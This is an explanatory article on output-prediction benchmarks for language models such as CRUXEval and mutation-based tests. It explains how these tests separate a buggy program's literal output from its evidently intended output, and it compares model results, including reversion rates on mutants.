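# Benchmarks that separate a program's literal output from its evidently intended output

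## Literal output and intended output

Output prediction is the task of stating what a given program returns or prints on a given input, without running it. Researchers use it to test how well language models follow the execution of code. For a correct program the task has one answer. For a program with a mistake in it there are two plausible ones, as in this short Python function:

```python
def sum_list(nums):
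    total = 0
    for i in range(len(nums) - 1):
        total += nums[i]
    return total

sum_list([4, 1, 7])
```

The list has three elements, so `range(len(nums) - 1)` is `range(2)`, and the loop visits positions 0 and 1 (Python counts from zero). The total goes from 0 to 4 and then to 5. The loop ends before it reaches the 7, so the function returns 5. A reader can tell from the function's name and the running total that it was meant to return 12.

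Here the literal output is 5, which is what the program produces when someone runs it as written. The intended output is 12, which is what it would produce if it did what its form, name or comments evidently indicate. This definition does not depend on what the programmer privately wanted. If the programmer meant `sum_list` to leave out the last entry, say because it holds a checksum, and chose a poor name, the intended output is still 12, because that is what a competent reader would infer from the text. The inference would be a little weaker if the function were named `f`, because `range(len(nums) - 1)` is an ordinary loop header in correct code that compares each element with its neighbour.

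The builder of a benchmark can find a program's literal output without inference, by running the program and storing the result. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), a widely used collection of short Python functions, obtained its reference answers this way. It also scored replies by execution, putting the model's answer into an assertion, a statement that raises an error if it is false, and counting the answer as correct if the assertion passed. For example, `assert sum_list([4, 1, 7]) == 5` passes if the function returns 5, even though the correct sum is 12. The method needs only a deterministic program, one that gives the same output on every run.

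### Why a model may answer 12

One way to reach 5 is to trace the program by working out the range, then updating the total step by step. A language model can do this in its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its final answer. This can help a good deal with output prediction. Gu and colleagues found in early 2024 that chain of thought raised GPT-4's score on CRUXEval from 63% to 82%. But a model can also skip the trace, recognise the function as a list sum, add the three numbers and answer 12.

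Training plausibly favours that shortcut. Language models learn from large amounts of published code, most of which works, at least on ordinary inputs. When that code includes a function called `sum_list` and an example of its use, the result in the example is nearly always the sum. A model that has learned this association will be right almost every time it relies on it, and the `- 1` is only slight evidence that this case is an exception. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) describes the same behaviour with a sorting routine. If someone changes the loop bounds slightly and asks for the result, the model often "simply guesses the standard sorted output". The paper gives this example as motivation; its experiments asked models whether a program would run or halt with an error.

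*When Names Disappear* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It reports that obscuring a program's identifiers lowered models' accuracy on questions about its execution, even though the program's behaviour was unchanged. The paper's interpretation is that names act as retrieval cues for memorised pairs of code and output. If so, a model may recall 12 from the name `sum_list` before it starts tracing the code.

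A shortcut of this kind can still produce correct answers, which makes it hard to notice. In *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* (2024), La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, now a very old model, sorting routines together with lists of 10 to 40 random integers. On the longest lists, the model stopped simulating the routine and just wrote out the numbers in order, which they called a "lazy execution regime". These answers were accurate because the routines did sort.

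Models also tend to respond to the intended program when they diagnose errors. *PyMETA* (2026), which studies how models classify faults in student code, includes a leap-year program in which the student had typed a full-width colon, a character from East Asian typefaces. Python cannot parse that character, so the program never starts. The model reported a logic error and explained that the leap-year conditions had the wrong structure, which is a comment on the program the student was trying to write.

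### What a score on correct programs leaves open

If someone repairs the function by changing the loop header to `range(len(nums))`, it returns 12 on `[4, 1, 7]`. A model that traces the loop answers 12, as does one that reads the function's name and adds up the list, so both are marked correct.

Suppose a model traces a fraction *t* of the programs in a benchmark without error and correctly guesses the intended output of the rest. If every program is correct, the intended output is also the literal output, so the model's accuracy is *t* + (1 − *t*) = 1 for any value of *t*. If every program contains a fault that changes its output, the guesses are all wrong and accuracy is *t*. Real models also make mistakes in tracing and in guessing, so their accuracy will not match these values exactly, but adding more correct programs still would not reveal *t*.

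The usual remedy is to alter correct programs on purpose. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small change that alters its behaviour. The original and its mutant, tested on the same input, form a matched pair. The repaired `sum_list`, which outputs 12, and the faulty one, which outputs 5, are such a pair.

Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, paired common list-processing functions, which any model will have met many times, with mutated versions. They reported pass@1, the probability that a single sampled answer is correct, estimated from five answers per problem, so a model that gave the correct output in three of the five scored 0.6 on that problem. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and o3-mini, released in January 2025, both scored 100% on the original programs, but on the mutants GPT-4o scored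 80.1% and o3-mini 99.9%. DeepSeek-Coder 33B, released in late 2023, fell from 91.7% on the originals to 37.3% on the mutants, and many of its wrong answers were reversions, in which it gave the output of the other program in the pair.

These models are old, and o3-mini's result already showed that a model can handle short mutants with almost no loss. Still, testing on the originals alone could not have shown which model had this ability.

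Both programs in a matched pair can be correct. *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) pairs well-known algorithms with slight variations of the same length and computational complexity. In one pair, the first program sums the first *n* natural numbers, and the variation adds the even numbers and subtracts the odd ones. For *n* = 4 the outputs are 10 and 2. For the variation, 10 is the "intended" output only in the sense that the familiar form of the code suggests it. The experimenters removed the function names before testing, so any tendency to answer 10 for the variation would have to come from the structure of the code.

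### Three requirements for a test item

To separate tracing from guessing, a benchmark item needs an input on which the literal and intended outputs differ, a record of both outputs, and a question that makes clear which one the model should give.

A faulty program can still return the intended output. `sum_list([4, 1, 0])` returns 5, which is also the full sum, and the faulty and correct versions both return 0 on an empty list. The faulty function returns the true sum minus the last element, so the two outputs differ only when the list ends in a nonzero number. An input on which they differ, such as `[4, 1, 7]`, is called a discriminating input. A model that is guessing would still pass on `[4, 1, 0]` because both outputs are the same.

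*The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested models on programs that language models had written and that were wrong in ways a weak check would miss. The models had to predict each program's output from its code, without seeing the problem it was supposed to solve. They did far better on inputs where the faulty program happened to give the right answer than on inputs where it did not. When the program gave a wrong answer, models other than GPT-4 frequently predicted the output that a correct program would have produced, in some cases more often than the program's actual output. GPT-4 did so much less, though still on a sizable number of items. Averaging the results over both kinds of input would have hidden most of this.

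Recording both outputs makes wrong answers easier to interpret. A benchmark that stores only the literal output of `sum_list([4, 1, 7])`, which is 5, can mark other replies as wrong but can't distinguish between them. A reply of 4 suggests that the model ended the loop too soon, and 6 looks like a slip in adding 4 and 1. One would expect 12, the intended output, from a model that ignored the loop bound. In a matched pair, running the original program gives the intended output. Without an original, someone has to write down the intended output and be able to defend it.

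Even then, a single answer of 12 is weak evidence, because a model could trace the loop carefully but get the endpoint of `range` wrong and reach the same number. If, across many items with different faults, a model's errors give the intended output much more often than other wrong values, tracing mistakes become an unlikely explanation.

12 can be a reasonable answer. Someone who pastes `sum_list` into a chat window and asks what it gives for `[4, 1, 7]` may not know that the loop is wrong. They may want the sum of their numbers, or they may be documenting the function as it will work after the next fix. For them, "12" could be more useful than "5" alone, and a remark about the loop bound could be more useful than either.

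A recent experiment on test writing shows how the ambiguity can make a result hard to interpret. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) started with a program that reads *n* strings and prints the number of distinct ones. They changed `range(n)` to `range(n - 1)`, the same edit that separates the two versions of `sum_list`, and asked GPT-5.2 to write tests for the changed program without showing it the original. One test supplied ten distinct strings and asserted that the program would print 10, but it printed 9. Across eight models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, more than 99% of the 23,977 tests that failed on changed programs passed on the originals.

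Haroon and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely on patterns from training instead of the code in front of them. They may well be right, and 9 is the correct value because their prompt asked for tests that pass on the code as given. But tests are also meant to catch bugs, and a human tester who saw that loop might write 10 on purpose. The models had no specification showing whether the shorter loop was deliberate, so the experiment cannot fully separate a model that missed the change from one that noticed it and took it for a mistake.

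Output prediction can avoid this difficulty because the prompt can state that the code may contain errors and ask for whatever the code returns when run. A benchmark could instead ask for the intended output, but that would test something else. Once the request is explicit, 12 is wrong, even if it might have been a sensible answer in another conversation. The benchmark measures whether the model can give the literal output when asked for it, not which answer the model should prefer when the request is vague.

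*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) points out that maintaining software can require knowing what a buggy program actually does on the input that makes it fail. A programmer debugging `sum_list` already knows that the output should be 12 and needs to know why it is 5.

The same holds when a model checks its own code. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, trained models to write several candidate solutions to a programming problem, predict what each would print on the problem's public tests, and submit the candidate that they predicted would pass the most. If a test expects 12 and the model predicts that the faulty `sum_list` will print 12, it approves the faulty function. If it made the same error with every candidate, all of them would tie, and since the procedure breaks ties at random,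 selection would be no better than choosing a candidate at random. Selection by predicted output solved more problems than submitting a single attempt, so the predictions must have missed the expected output more often for faulty candidates than for sound ones.

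## CRUXEval and what plain output prediction measures

Gu and colleagues released CRUXEval in January 2024 to test whether models could follow short, simple code at all. It consists of 800 Python functions, each with one input and the output it returns, and none contains a planted mistake. In CRUXEval-O, the output-prediction task, the model sees the function and the input and has to supply the output. A companion task, CRUXEval-I, gives the model the function and an output and asks for any input that would produce it. Researchers still use CRUXEval-O to compare models, so it matters how much of a score comes from tracing the code and how much from guessing.

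### How Gu and colleagues built it

Gu and colleagues used Code Llama 34B, an open model from Meta, to write the functions. They gave it the name of a method from Python's standard library, such as `str.zfill`, which pads a string with zeros, and asked for a function that used the method and for five test inputs. They used 69 methods: 47 for strings, 11 for dictionaries and 11 for lists. Every prompt also included two handwritten examples, one with a string method and one with a list method. When these examples stayed the same, the model soon repeated itself, producing only about 5,000 distinct functions in about 60,000 attempts, so the researchers rotated through 25 pairs of examples. They ran the functions to get the outputs, and ended up with 102,000 functions and 489,306 input-output pairs.

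Filtering removed most of these. The compile-time filters kept a function only if it had between 75 and 300 characters, contained no syntax errors, used all of its arguments and fitted the form `assert f(input) == output`. The run-time filters required it to finish within two seconds without an uncaught exception. They also excluded floating-point operations, true division and exponentiation. Any other integer operation needed at least one operand no larger than 3, and string and list operations needed at least one argument of length 3 or less. The researchers also tried to remove imports, randomness and side effects such as reading input. They wanted problems that a good programmer could solve in a minute or so without taking notes, so that a wrong answer would not simply reflect hard arithmetic. They then drew 800 of the remaining functions at random, each 3 to 13 lines long.

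None of these filters checks whether a function does anything sensible. The faulty `sum_list` from the previous section, renamed `f`, would qualify on the input `[4, 1, 7]`, because its only additions are 0 + 4 and 4 + 1. The repaired version would be excluded on the same input, because it has to add 5 and 7. CRUXEval can therefore contain functions that a reader would call buggy, but it doesn't label them. The prompt that asked GPT models for a direct answer included a warning that the code "may contain errors".

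Gu and colleagues also tried taking functions from Python's `operator` module, after they saw GPT-4 read the symbol `^` as a power. In Python, `^` means bitwise exclusive or, so GPT-4 had misread the code's evident meaning. Most of the resulting functions were either trivial or heavy on calculation, and the researchers left the module out.

Scoring by assertion compares values, so `'xxxxaa'` and `"xxxxaa"` count as the same answer, but the reply must still be in the right form. The public CRUXEval leaderboard marks answers that break the format as wrong. Its prompts also differ from those in the original paper, which shifts the scores slightly. Format can matter a good deal for small models. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) scored small open models on 200 of the 800 items, and its results at half a billion parameters suggest that formatting accounts for much of the gap between two models'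 raw scores.

Gu and colleagues chose the number of items by drawing repeated random samples of different sizes from about 1,700 items and checking how often a weaker model outscored a stronger one. With 800 items, Code Llama 34B reliably outscored Code Llama 13B. They estimated that, for a single model, the choice of items adds about 1.5 percentage points of noise and sampling the model's answers adds about 0.2. Comparisons between two models are usually less noisy, because the same items tend to be hard for both.

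On CRUXEval, 1.5 percentage points is twelve items. If one model predicted the output a function appears meant to return, instead of the one it does return, on ten more items than another model, the difference would barely be visible in their total scores.

### Functions without an evident purpose

Every function in CRUXEval is named `f`, and most inputs look random. Both make the output harder to guess. Let *t* again be the fraction of programs that a model traces without error, and let *g* be the chance that its guess on one of the others is right. Its accuracy is then *t* + (1 − *t*)*g*. The previous section took *g* to be 1 for correct programs, but *g* is lower in CRUXEval, so accuracy is closer to *t*.

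It is unclear how far *t* is below the measured accuracy, because that depends on how often guesses succeed. At 82% accuracy, *t* is 82% if guesses never succeed, but about 74% if 30% of them do. Some of the functions can return only one of two values, so a blind guess has a 50% chance of being right.

A side experiment by Gu and colleagues indicates how much the choice of inputs affects scores. With a different prompt and a looser filter, they built test sets from functions written by different models. Code Llama 34B predicted 25.4% of outputs correctly on its own functions and 50.7% on GPT-3.5's. After reading some of the functions, they concluded that GPT-3.5 had chosen inputs whose outputs were easier to predict, such as `f("abcde")` where Code Llama might have written `f("mai2!")`.

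Variable names seem to have helped less. When Gu and colleagues replaced them with `x0`, `x1` and so on, three Code Llama models lost between 2.0 and 2.4 points on output prediction. The function names were already uninformative, so this measures only the effect of the remaining names, and only for models that got fewer than half of the items right.

The same design makes it hard to recognise when a model has guessed the intended output. One function in the CRUXEval paper removes elements alternately from the end and the front of a list, for no apparent reason. It has no intended output other than its actual output, so a wrong answer can't be explained as a guess at what the function was meant to return. For much of the benchmark, nobody could write down a separate intended output, and where someone could, two readers might disagree about it.

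### What GPT-4's errors look like

Gu and colleagues open their paper with two functions that GPT-4 got wrong. The first works on strings:

```python
def f(string):
    string_x = string.rstrip("a")
    string = string_x.rstrip("e")
    return string

f("xxxxaaee")
```

`rstrip("a")` removes every `a` from the right end of a string and stops at the first other character. Since `"xxxxaaee"` ends in `e`, the first line removes nothing. The second line removes the two `e`s, and the function returns `"xxxxaa"`. GPT-4 answered `"xxxx"`, which the function would return if it stripped both letters together or stripped the `e`s first. A reader might well think the author meant to remove all the trailing `a`s and `e`s.

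Yet in one instance GPT-4 solved the reverse task for this function. Asked for an input that leads to `"xxxxaa"`, it gave `"xxxxaae"`, which works only because the line that strips the `a`s runs before the line that strips the `e`s.

The other function, shown here with its variables renamed, extends a list while reading from it:

```python
def f(items):
    n = len(items)
    for k in range(1 - n, 0):
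        items.append(items[k])
    return items

f([2, 6, 1, 3, 1])
```

Negative positions count from the end of the list, and `k` takes the values −4, −3, −2 and −1. At −4, the function reads 6 and appends it. The list now has six elements, so position −3 holds 3 instead of 1. The last two steps both read 6, and the result is `[2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6]`. GPT-4 answered `[2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1]`, copying the last four elements of the original list in order, as if the list did not grow.

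That, too, could be a guess at a purpose, since "repeat everything but the first element" is a more natural job for a function than the one this code performs. The purpose would be a human's, because the function is one of the handwritten examples that Gu and colleagues showed to Code Llama. But GPT-4's error on a variant that appends each element twice suggests a more mundane cause. In its written reasoning, GPT-4 recorded the longer list correctly after the first step, then read the value at position −3 from the original list. Failing to use the updated list would be enough to explain this error, and in the simpler function the same mistake gives exactly the answer that a guess at the purpose would give.

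A better candidate for a guess comes from the 22 problems on which GPT-4, even with chain of thought, failed all ten attempts at both tasks:

```python
def f(prefix, s):
    return str.removeprefix(prefix, s)

f('hymi', 'hymifulhxhzpnyihyf')
```

Called this way, `removeprefix` removes its second argument from the front of its first. The short string `'hymi'` does not begin with the long one, so the function returns `'hymi'` unchanged. GPT-4 answered `'fulhxhzpnyihyf'`, the long string with `'hymi'` removed, which is what a reader would expect from the parameter name `prefix`. Gu and colleagues suspected that the name had misled GPT-4. It may also have mixed up the order of the arguments, since programmers seldom call the method this way.

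The pool of generated functions that supplied further examples contains a similar case. The function body is `fill[:n] + match`, with `match = '9'`, `fill = '8'` and `n = 2`. Because `fill` has only one character, `fill[:2]` is `'8'` and the function returns `'89'`. Without chain of thought, GPT-4 answered `'889'`, as if the function padded the text with two 8s.

A model that repeatedly gives the same wrong answer is not necessarily guessing at the function's intended output. One function returns `'Half Life'` for numbers between 0 and 1000 other than 6174, and `'Not found'` otherwise. Given 6173, GPT-4 with chain of thought consistently answered `'Half Life'` because it judged 6173 to be less than 1000. Nothing in the function's apparent purpose suggests that answer, and GPT-4 got the comparison right when asked about it on its own.

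CRUXEval marks all of these replies as wrong without sorting them. The replies are public, so someone could sort them later, but they would first have to write an intended output for each function that has one. Matched pairs make that step unnecessary.

### Scores since 2024

Gu and colleagues tested the October 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so those scores are now out of date. GPT-4 led by a wide margin. They also found that skill at writing code did not guarantee skill at predicting its output. WizardCoder 34B, a version of Code Llama 34B further trained on data distilled from GPT models, scored 73.2% on HumanEval, a test of writing short functions, while its predecessor scored 53.7%. On CRUXEval-O the two models scored almost the same, at 41.2% and 41.1%.

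*CWM* (2025) reports the highest score since then, 94.3%, for Code World Model, an open 32-billion-parameter model that Meta's FAIR CodeGen team trained on recorded program runs. The model reasoned freely before giving each answer. The table lists its score with those of the earlier models.

| Model | Source | Answering at once | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B | Gu and colleagues | 38.4% | 39.3% |
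| Code Llama 34B | Gu and colleagues | 41.1% | 46.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Gu and colleagues | 50.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4 | Gu and colleagues | 63.4% | 81.9% |
| Code World Model 32B | *CWM* | 66.6% | 94.3% |

When Code World Model answered immediately, it did only slightly better than GPT-4 had two years earlier. Most of its lead came from writing out steps before answering, and the weakest model in the table gained almost nothing from doing this.

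*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, October 2026) found the same dependence on reasoning in larger programs, taken mostly from programming contests. The models had no tools. On the shorter-running input for each program, gpt-5.6-sol predicted 93.0% of final outputs with high reasoning and 46.2% at its provider's minimal setting, while deepseek-v4-pro predicted 91.5% and 19.2%. Accuracy was lower on inputs that made the same programs run longer, but a current model that can reason at length should easily predict the outputs of CRUXEval's thirteen-line functions.

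Code World Model scores 94.3% on CRUXEval, missing about 46 of the 800 items. Only some of those functions have a purpose that a model could mistake for their behaviour, so there are few relevant errors to study.

### Training on execution traces

An execution trace records a program's run line by line, with the values of its variables after each step. Meta's team collected traces from more than 120 million Python functions. To measure their effect, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on general data and then continued its training on several data mixtures. The model scored 44.6% on CRUXEval-O when the mixture included records of code changes from GitHub but no traces, and 73.9% when the team added the traces. Input prediction improved much less, from 45.8% to 51.5%. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in software projects, barely changed, from 18.6% to 18.4%.

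So a model can become far better at stating what code returns without becoming any better at repairing it. Training on traces may also weaken the habit of answering with the intended output, because a trace records what the interpreter did, whether or not the program was right. Part of Meta's data came from solutions to contest problems that another model had written, and the team deliberately kept a balance of correct and incorrect ones. For an incorrect solution, the training target is the literal output. The ablation cannot confirm that this caused the gain, because CRUXEval-O does not separate reversions from other errors, and a model that only made fewer bookkeeping errors would also improve.

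Trace training also makes small models competitive with much larger ones from 2024. In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate a debugger, the tool programmers use to pause a program and inspect its variables. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 83.2% on CRUXEval-O. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch scored 57.7%, well above Code Llama 34B.

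Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to avoid rewarding lucky guesses during training. Their model works through a program and states the variables after each block. It receives no reward for any block after its first mistake, and it receives the reward for the final answer only if every block was right. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 76.9% on CRUXEval-O, compared with 73.5% for a method that rewards only the final answer. The two methods also differ in how they sample attempts and lay out the trace, so the reward rule may not account for the whole difference.

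Models with this training still make errors, and many of those errors have nothing to do with the program's purpose. In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) ran Code World Model on all 800 items in its line-by-line mode, and it got 85.0% right. Strings made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong predictions, and `rstrip` was one of the methods that caused trouble. Rahmani blames tokenization, the step that cuts text into chunks before a model reads it. The same characters can fall into different chunks depending on their neighbours, so the model may fail to find a separator that is there.

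In a controlled test, Rahmani nested simple operations up to five deep. Code World Model made no mistakes with types other than strings, such as numbers, lists and sets, though there were only ten programs of each kind. With strings, it got 75% right at two levels of nesting and 25% at five.

Tokenization could also explain GPT-4's answer of `"xxxx"`, and Gu and colleagues suspected it in some of the model's other string errors. But while it would explain why a model mishandles `"xxxxaaee"`, it doesn't particularly explain why the wrong answer is the tidy one. A single item can't settle the question, but a count over many items with recorded intended outputs could.

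### Other languages and contest code

*CRUXEval-X* (2024) extends the benchmark to 19 programming languages, using language models to translate the functions. A model that fixes an odd loop while translating would produce a function that returns the original's evidently intended output instead of its actual output. Running the translated function on the original input reveals the fix whenever those two outputs differ.

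LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems from sites such as LeetCode and AtCoder, includes an execution task with 479 items. Unlike CRUXEval's code, its programs have a purpose, which is to solve the contest problem. Before Qin and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 68.7% on CRUXEval-O and 67.9% on LiveCodeBench when it traced the code after seeing one example. After training on LeetCode programs, it gained 8 points on CRUXEval-O and 18 on LiveCodeBench, even though the researchers had removed training samples that closely resembled the test items. The model may have become better at tracing that style of code or at guessing what such code is for, and both lead to the same answer when the contest solution works.

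## Mutated programs with two recorded answers

As with `sum_list`, mutating a contest solution distinguishes tracing the code from guessing its purpose. Yang and colleagues automated this in April 2025. They took the idea from mutation testing, in which programmers add small faults to a program to see whether its tests detect them.

### How the procedure makes a mutant

The procedure starts with a set of problems, each consisting of a program and one input. For each problem it does the following:

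1. Make every mutant that one change can produce, using the five kinds of change in the table below.
2. Run each mutant on the input and discard those that raise an error.
3. Discard those that return the same output as the original.
4. Of the mutants that remain, keep the one whose line coverage (the set of lines that run) is closest to the original's. If several tie, pick one at random.
5. If no mutant remains, drop the original from the benchmark as well.

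| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic operator | `a + b` becomes `a - b` |
| Relational operator | `a < b` becomes `a <= b` |
| Logical operator | `a and b` becomes `a or b` |
| Keyword | `continue` becomes `break` |
| Numeric literal | `1` becomes `0` |

One of the programs copies part of a list:

```python
def slice(lst, start, end):
    result = []
    for i in range(len(lst)):
        if i >= start and i < end:
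            result.append(lst[i])
    return result

slice([10, 20, 30, 40, 50], 2, 5)
```

The original function returns `[30, 40, 50]`. Changing `i < end` to `i <= end` doesn't change the output, because `i` never goes above 4, so step 3 discards that mutant. Changing `and` to `or` returns the whole list, because every position is at least 2 or below 5. Changing `>=` to `>` leaves out position 2 and returns `[40, 50]`. The last two mutants both run every line of the function, as the original does, so step 4 would choose between them at random. Yang and colleagues print the pair with the `>` mutant.

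Step 2 limits the task to predicting values. A single change often makes a program crash. Plein, Zidane and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Change Prediction*, mutated small Python programs with a wider range of changes, and only 2,065 of the 5,241 samples in their main set ran without an error. Predicting a crash also seems to be a separate skill. Spiess and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 named the right exception for 14.8% of crashing inputs and Gemini 3 Pro for 48.6%, although both scored 99% on CRUXEval's own inputs. They suspect that models sometimes invent a plausible normal output because the prompt asks for one. A mutation benchmark could easily count such an answer as a reversion by mistake.

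Step 3 makes every input a discriminating input. Without it, some items would have a single answer that counted as both correct and a reversion. Such items could be common. In *MLIRBench* (Maganti, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of mutated compiler code, replacing one operation with another changed the output in only 22% of pairs in one of the two code formats and 6% in the other. Changing constants and other parameters altered the output about half the time.

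Step 4 guards against mutants that are too easy. If a change makes a condition on the first line always true, the function may return on the second line, leaving little to trace. Line coverage is a rough check, though, because it doesn't measure how often a line runs. The `or` mutant of `slice` has the same coverage as the original, even though it appends five elements instead of three.

Because of step 5, the originals and the mutants come from the same programs with the same inputs, so the choice of programs cannot explain a difference in scores.

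The benchmark records the original program's output as the second answer without checking whether the mutant looks like a mistake. This works well for `slice`, since the mutant keeps the function's name and a reader would still expect it to include the starting position. In a function with a vaguer name, replacing `+` with `-` might produce something just as sensible as the original. The second answer would then be the more familiar output, but a reader would have little reason to think it was the intended one.

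### Four measures

Yang and colleagues showed each model the original and the mutant in separate prompts, with the instruction to execute the code exactly as written even if it was incorrect. For `slice`, they would classify the answers like this:

| Program shown | Answer `[30, 40, 50]` | Answer `[40, 50]` |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original correctness | Original reversion |
| Mutant | Mutation reversion | Mutation correctness |

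Any other answer, such as `[30, 40]`, is wrong but does not count as a reversion. All four measures are pass@1 rates. If a model is shown the mutant five times and answers `[40, 50]` three times, `[30, 40, 50]` once and `[50]` once, it scores 0.6 for mutation correctness and 0.2 for mutation reversion on that problem.

The two reversion rates leave out problems with Boolean outputs because including them would count ordinary errors as reversions. Step 3 ensures that the original and the mutant return different outputs, so if one returns `True`, the other returns `False`. Any wrong Boolean answer therefore matches the other program's output, even if the model only made a mistake tracing a loop.

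A milder form of the problem remains when a program has few possible outputs. A binary search in a five-element list returns a position from 0 to 4, or −1 if the value is missing, so a tracing error has a fair chance of producing the other program's output by accident.

### Results on common list functions

To find programs that any model would know, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to generate 100 common list functions, such as merging two lists or finding their intersection. They added ten sorting algorithms and two search algorithms by hand. GPT-4o then wrote the code for all 112, with descriptive names, no comments and few built-in functions, so that the logic would be visible in the code. It also wrote three short inputs for each function. The researchers called the result LLM-List.

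The reasoning models (QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) received no worked example, while the other models received one and wrote out their steps before answering. The table's last column is the reversion rate on mutants minus the rate on originals.

| Model | Correct, originals | Correct, mutants | Reversion, originals | Reversion, mutants | Difference in reversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 85.4% | 31.6% | 3.1% | 55.5% | 52.4 |
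| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 91.7% | 37.3% | 2.3% | 54.0% | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 94.1% | 58.7% | 1.7% | 29.7% | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 97.1% | 70.3% | 0.8% | 22.4% | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99.6% | 73.4% | 0.0% | 26.1% | 26.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.3% | 68.1% | 0.3% | 28.5% | 28.2 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 80.1% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 16.0 |
| QwQ 32B | 100.0% | 95.7% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.6 |
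| o3-mini | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

DeepSeek-Coder 33B gave the original program's output for a mutant more often than it gave the mutant's correct output. GPT-4o got every original right but gave the original's output for 16.0% of mutants. o3-mini never made this error. GPT-4o had written the programs, which might have made the originals especially easy for it, but six other models also got at least 97% of the originals right.

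Larger models sometimes reverted more often. Between the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, accuracy on mutants rose from 70.3% to 73.4%, but reversion also rose, from 22.4% to 26.1%. The larger model seems to have made fewer ordinary mistakes without becoming less likely to give the familiar program's answer. Models trained to reason at length reverted much less often. QwQ, with about as many parameters as the largest Qwen2.5-Coder, reverted on only 3.0% of mutants.

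The older models' accuracy on originals stayed high however long the function was, but on mutants it fell as the functions grew, and the models reverted more often. For functions of around 15 lines, DeepSeek-Coder 33B scored 80 points lower on mutants than on originals and reverted on 77% of the mutants. GPT-4o and the largest Qwen2.5-Coder also did noticeably worse on longer mutants. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini stayed close to perfect at every length.

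One would expect this if the older models were often guessing. A longer function takes more work to trace and offers more chances for error, but a sorting routine is about as easy to recognise at 15 lines as at 8. When a model can't complete the trace, a guess based on the familiar routine gives the right answer on the originals but produces a reversion on the mutants.

### Why reversion on originals matters

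Reversion on mutants alone does not show that a model is biased towards the familiar program. A model tracing the mutant of `slice` can misread `>` as `>=` and answer `[30, 40, 50]`, which counts as a reversion even though the usual meaning of slicing had no influence on the answer. On the original program, the opposite misreading produces the mutant's output. Carelessness should produce both errors at similar rates, whereas familiarity should produce only the first.

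A simple model makes the comparison precise. Let *p* be the fraction of problems on which a language model relies on familiarity and gives the original's output, whichever version it sees. It traces the program on the rest, and *s* is the chance that a slip in the trace leads to the other version's output. The two reversion rates are then:

- on originals, (1 − *p*)*s*
- on mutants, *p* + (1 − *p*)*s*

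Subtracting the first from the second leaves *p*. For DeepSeek-Coder 33B on LLM-List, this is 54.0 − 2.3 = 51.7 points, so *p* is about 52% and *s* is just under 5%. The subtraction also removes accidental matches like the binary-search one, provided they are equally common in both directions.

The correction is small on LLM-List, because the models rarely reverted on originals, but it matters more on harder code. On contest solutions written after its training cutoff, the same model reverted on 16.0% of mutants and 12.8% of originals, which leaves a pull of only about 3 points.

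The model assumes that slips are equally likely in both directions and that the language model relies on familiarity equally often for both versions. The second assumption may well fail, because the odd operator in a mutant might lead the language model to trace it more carefully than the original. In that case, as long as *s* is small, the difference will mostly reflect how often the language model guesses on mutants, which is still useful to know.

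### Variants written by hand

La Malfa and colleagues had made a similar comparison in 2024 with five well-known algorithms, each paired with a variation they chose themselves. They used the most common implementations on GitHub and replaced the names so a model would see only `f` or `g`. The outputs in the table are worked examples.

| Familiar program | Variation | Example | Two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
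| Fibonacci sequence | Padovan sequence | *n* = 7 | 13 and 5 |
| Ascending bubble sort | Descending bubble sort | `[3, 1, 2]` | `[1, 2, 3]` and `[3, 2, 1]` |
| Sum of the numbers below *n* | Even numbers added, odd ones subtracted | *n* = 4 | 6 and −2 |
| Test whether *n* is prime | Test whether *n* + 1 is prime | *n* = 6 | `False` and `True` |
| Sum of a Collatz sequence | Sum of its even members | Sequence starting at 3 | 49 and 40 |

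In the Padovan sequence, each number is the sum of the numbers two and three places back. A Collatz sequence halves even numbers, and triples odd numbers and adds one. The third pair loops over `range(n)`, which starts at 0 and stops before *n*. Counting from 1 to 4 instead would give 10 and 2.

GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B were accurate on the familiar algorithms and did much worse on the variations, over 50 runs of each.

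Some of the drop may have causes other than familiarity, because several variations differ from their originals by more than one small change. The Padovan function has different starting values and an extra variable to track. The descending sort compares neighbours with `0 > v[j] - v[j+1]`, which takes a little more thought than `v[j] < v[j+1]`. The two prime tests also agree on some inputs. For *n* = 9, both return `False` because neither 9 nor 10 is prime.

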